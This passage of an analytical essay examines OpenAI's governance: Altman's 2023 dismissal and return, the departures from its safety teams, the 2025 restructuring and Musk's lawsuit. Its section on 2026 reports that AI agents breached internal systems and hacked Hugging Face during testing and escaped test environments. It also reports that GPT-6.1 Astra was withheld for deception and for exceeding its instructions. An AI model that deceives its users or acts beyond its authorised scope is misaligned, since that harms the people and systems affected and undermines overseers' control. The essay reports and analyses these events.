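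Brockman gave a gentler account in his Stratechery interview. He said the crisis came from "interpersonal tensions" that the company had not dealt with early enough, and had little to do with technology. He did not think the sudden success of ChatGPT had directly caused it. He was at Altman's side in the aftermath, but he did not take part in the four directors' deliberations. As OpenAI's president, he benefits from an account in which nobody in particular was at fault, and Sutskever had sent the board a separate memo criticising him. Even so, his explanation is closer to the trust reading than to the safety reading. He says little about whether Altman's actions caused the tensions.

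The board's mistakes explain very well why the dismissal failed. They can't explain why the directors wanted to dismiss Altman in the first place.

### Why he came back

The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, 17 days before the special committee hired WilmerHale to conduct an inquiry, so the inquiry's findings played no part in his return. OpenAI published them the following March, and they could justify his return only afterwards.

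WilmerHale's findings were a weaker endorsement of Altman than "cleared" would suggest. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the directors had not been obliged to dismiss him. It also concluded that they had been entitled to do so and that their public statement had accurately set out their reasons. In the published summary, the firm left open whether Altman had lied to them. The new board then expressed full confidence in him and gave him back his seat on the board.

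Altman came back because the staff and investors could do more damage to OpenAI than the directors were willing to accept. According to Insper, it was clear by Monday that the board could not keep control of the company. *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had warned on Sunday that it would be ominous if investors overpowered the board.

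Sutskever's change of sides is the best evidence for this explanation. He supported Altman's return without withdrawing the 52 pages he had written or saying that he had been wrong about Altman's honesty. At the trial he said he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, and in his deposition he denied that he had worried about losing his stake in it.

The letter showed that hundreds of people who worked with Altman wanted him back, but it didn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss him. Their support counts for something, especially as evidence that most of them didn't feel mistreated. But while the staff could judge Altman as a boss, they had no way of knowing what he had told the board. Sutskever had sent his memo only to the three independent directors, and at most Murati had seen it as well.

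The old directors won real concessions when they agreed to Altman's return. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and he had to face an inquiry. However, the inquiry reported to a board formed under the agreement to bring him back.

### Could the crisis have destroyed OpenAI completely?

Entrala is right that OpenAI was in serious danger. Its executives told the directors so directly, and Sutskever came to agree, though he had strong reasons to want the dismissal to succeed. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Altman and Brockman also had a fallback plan to start their own company.

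Still, a threat to resign is also a way of bargaining. Each new signature made the letter safer to sign, because a board facing the loss of nearly all the staff was likely to give in before anyone had to leave. If the board had held out, some of the signatories would probably have stayed. Microsoft would have had to compensate those who joined it for the OpenAI stakes they gave up, and it would have needed time to rebuild their work.

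"Complete destruction" also overstates the worst case. The charity would still have existed and controlled its models, and most of the researchers would have continued similar work at Microsoft. A merger with Anthropic would have ended OpenAI's independence but kept some of what it had built. Entrala would be right to make the narrower claim that the crisis could have destroyed OpenAI as a working company within weeks.

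## Safety departures and the move to a for-profit company

Altman returned to OpenAI with almost all of his staff, but within six months both leaders of its research on controlling future AI had left. In October 2025 the company replaced its investors' capped returns with ordinary shares. Entrala says in his video that dependence on Microsoft's money had already caused tension at OpenAI, and at first sight these later events seem to continue that tension.

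No later statement by Entrala on the departures, the new structure or Altman was found, but he may well have made one on his YouTube channel, blog or newsletter. He still covers AI and, according to the Colombian site Sur, interviewed Hinton in about December 2025.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, with Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike in charge. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was less generous than it sounded, because the amount was fixed. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 two years later, the promise would still cover only 20 units, or 2% of the new total.

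Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The researchers needed the chips at the time, even if OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver them.

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, but Leike wrote on X on 17 May that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

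Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer post, he and Brockman defended the company's record, pointing to the safety work it had done before releasing GPT-4. They also said they were fine with delaying future releases to meet their safety standard, but they didn't address the missing computing power.

Leike's complaint supports the safety reading better than anything in the record of the November 2023 crisis. He had no vote in that dispute, and his complaint was about how OpenAI divided its resources, not about Altman's honesty. The promise of computing power also fits the trust reading, because OpenAI made it publicly and, if the reports are right, did not act as though it meant to keep it.

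In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI until that April, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff working on long-term AGI risks had left, and that about 16 of roughly 30 remained. He thought they had given up one by one rather than leaving as a group. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

Kokotajlo's figure is a former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted. OpenAI had many other people working on safety in a broader sense, such as preventing misuse of ChatGPT. Some of those who left may also have had better offers elsewhere. But so many departures from such a small group are hard to explain as ordinary turnover, especially when its best-known member had publicly given his reasons for leaving.

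Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, replacing Altman would not have solved the problem.

### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

On the day Leike published his criticism, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. It had no end date and barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose a stake that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

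Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the threat should never have been in the documents, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, with Altman's signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back former employees' vested equity. Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless that promise was mutual.

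Chief executives sign many papers without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't show that Altman lied. But either he knew about a threat he later disowned, or he missed one that affected hundreds of his employees. Neither is reassuring in someone whose directors had dismissed him six months earlier for a lack of candour. This is probably the best new evidence from 2024 for the trust reading, and it doesn't concern how fast OpenAI was building AI.

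The agreements also make it harder to interpret former employees' silence about OpenAI before May 2024, because those who said nothing may have been content or may have had a lot of money at stake.

### From capped returns to ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The charity would have received shares in the new company and spent its wealth on causes such as health, education and science, but it would no longer have controlled OpenAI.

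OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise enough money. In 2019 it had expected to need billions of dollars, and by late 2024 its competitors were investing hundreds of billions. OpenAI said that investors would supply capital on this scale only in return for conventional shares. It argued that if it couldn't raise the money, companies with no comparable mission would build AGI first, and its own good intentions would make little difference.

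The investors' terms support this argument. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but could cut its commitment heavily if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. The same terms are also the clearest evidence that commercial dependence was straining the mission, because they made funding conditional on removing the unusual structure OpenAI had created to keep investors from controlling it.

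The letter Not for Private Gain put the opposing case to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. It argued that control over AGI was the charity's most important asset, and that no amount of money for good causes could make up for losing it. A charity founded to make sure that AGI benefits everyone can't do that by funding hospitals while someone else decides what to build.

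The critics won a good part of this argument. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. It completed the reorganisation on 28 October, creating OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and renaming the charity the OpenAI Foundation. At closing, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later fundraising will have diluted these stakes.

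The Foundation has special voting rights that allow it to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but cannot appoint any directors, and neither can the employees and other investors who together own almost half. Microsoft's influence comes mainly from contracts, under which it had rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) includes a speaker's biography of Altman from April 2026 that describes the company as still "governed by the nonprofit and its original charter".

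The move to a for-profit company removed the cap on profits. In the earlier example of a $10 million investment, the investor would now keep the $4 billion above the cap. The Foundation gains only through its shares and a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Here the Foundation gave up most of the profits it would receive if OpenAI succeeded beyond anything in business history, in exchange for a stake then worth about $130 billion, roughly a thousand times what OpenAI had raised in donations. The Foundation is far better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but the old arrangement would probably have given the public more if OpenAI builds AGI and takes over much of the economy. OpenAI's founders wrote the rules for that second future, which is also close to one of the fears in Entrala's description of his video, that the "tyrannical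 monopoly" of a single company could replace capitalism.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

In November 2023 the charity's directors could dismiss Altman by a simple vote. He now answers to the board of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation wants to dismiss him and that board disagrees, the Foundation must first replace the board's members with people who will vote to dismiss him.

This extra step would have made little practical difference when the new structure took effect, because the two boards had almost the same members. Every director of the Foundation, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

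The change in the directors' duties may matter more. The old board could ignore investors' losses, while the directors of a public benefit corporation normally can't. Delaware's attorney general secured an exception under which OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. Kolter's committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

The old board, however, dismissed Altman over his honesty, and it isn't obvious that honesty would count as a safety question. If the directors learned that he had misled them about an unrelated business deal, they would have to consider how far the share price might fall if they dismissed him. They could ignore the share price if he had misled them about a safety review. Most of the complaints in Sutskever's memo would fall somewhere between these two cases, so a future board would have to discuss with its lawyers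 whether such complaints were safety questions before it voted.

The overlap between the boards is also a weakness, since people who run a company are poorly placed to supervise it for a charity. Entrala's video includes an earlier example. According to Video Highlight, DeepMind's founders agreed to sell only to a buyer that ruled out military use and accepted supervision by an independent council of technologists and philosophers. Facebook offered more money than Google but refused these terms. Google accepted them, then set up an oversight committee that included its own leaders Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt, as well as two of DeepMind's founders. OpenAI's Foundation has much stronger legal powers than that committee had, but it also relies on people who hold positions in both organisations.

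### Musk's lawsuit and Entrala's forecast

Entrala wrote in 2024 that Musk's lawsuit "could put an end to OpenAI as we know it today". Musk had filed that case in a California state court on 29 February. He dropped it in June, before it reached trial, and filed a new one in federal court in August.

The new case was a bigger threat. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the reorganisation while the case went on. By the spring 2026 trial, Musk wanted $150 billion from OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, according to Deseret News (2026). OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow down a competitor of Musk's own AI company, xAI.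 Musk denied this, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* suggested that the timing of his filings did not help him.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

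Musk announced that he would appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He has a point, because the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). They never decided whether OpenAI's commercial side had unlawfully enriched itself at the charity's expense, so OpenAI can't cite the verdict as proof that it kept its promises. But the time limit depended on when Musk knew of the alleged harm, so the finding weakens his claim that Altman and Brockman had acted behind his back. The judge also suggested that the finding would be hard to overturn because it concerned a question of fact.

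Entrala said only that the lawsuit "could" end OpenAI as people knew it, which was reasonable with $150 billion at stake. The lawsuit hasn't done so. The OpenAI of early 2024, with its capped profits and a charity directly in charge, no longer exists, but OpenAI made that change voluntarily, seven months before the verdict. The attorneys general had more influence on the outcome than Musk did, because OpenAI needed them not to object, so they could obtain changes without winning a trial. The verdict may even have helped OpenAI become more commercial because, as Fortune noted, it removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public.

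### Dangerous models in 2026

The new structure soon faced harder decisions than any the old board had faced. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had breached internal systems during testing and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unnamed source said this had changed how AI laboratories thought about scaling safely and that there was "a lot of real concern" among researchers.

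Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. Most came from an Anthropic model, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they distrusted Altman, so these results count against the idea that his conduct is the main source of the danger. The counts cannot be used to rank the two companies, though, because they depend on which models the institute tested and how.

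OpenAI had meanwhile slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to test it further, and released it on 3 September. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use in response. It also limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

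Both sides can cite this release, because OpenAI delayed and restricted a valuable product but still put its most dangerous model to date on the market within weeks. OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as "striving to regain the initiative".

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision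 and adds that the company had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns.

This is the best evidence against Leike's charge, at least as a description of OpenAI in 2026. The company gave up a finished product for safety reasons, as Altman and Brockman had said in 2024 it would be willing to do. But it also had commercial reasons. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and a public failure so soon after the Hugging Face incident would have been expensive. A model that served its customers perfectly but endangered everyone else would be a harder test of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

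The decision also doesn't show that the Foundation could stop a release that Altman wanted. According to Jackson, OpenAI seems to have acted on its own, and he thinks a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection would hold even if OpenAI's leaders were entirely trustworthy, because the public can't vote them out and a competitor may choose differently.

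In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman explained why he accepted some risk. He argued that releasing gradually more powerful systems is better than a sudden jump from weak AI to AGI, because it gives society time to adapt and teaches developers about faults they would not find in a laboratory. ChatGPT is a fairly good example of this, since its mistakes were mostly visible and people learned to expect them. The argument is weaker for a model that hides what it is doing, and weaker still if a single mistake can do irreversible damage. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it accepts some limit to the argument.

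Altman spoke at OpenAI's developer conference the day after the company confirmed that decision. ABC Color's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he compared the effect of AI to a new Renaissance rather than an Industrial Revolution. A few days later, David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's reports on the risks of its most advanced models, resigned after three and a half years. Perfil's *Renunció un referente de seguridad de OpenAI y cuestionó el rumbo* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's direction, used the word "unacceptable", and warned that the whole industry had to change its approach to safety as AI became more capable. His job let him see more of OpenAI's safety work than almost any outsider can, so holding back one model evidently did not end concerns about safety inside the company.

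Montoro (2026), in *Debemos garantizar que las personas sigan teniendo el control*, reports that by the end of November Altman was himself asking for limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and saying that people must remain in control. Leike and Sutskever had been working on how to keep people in control of such AI when their team ran short of chips.
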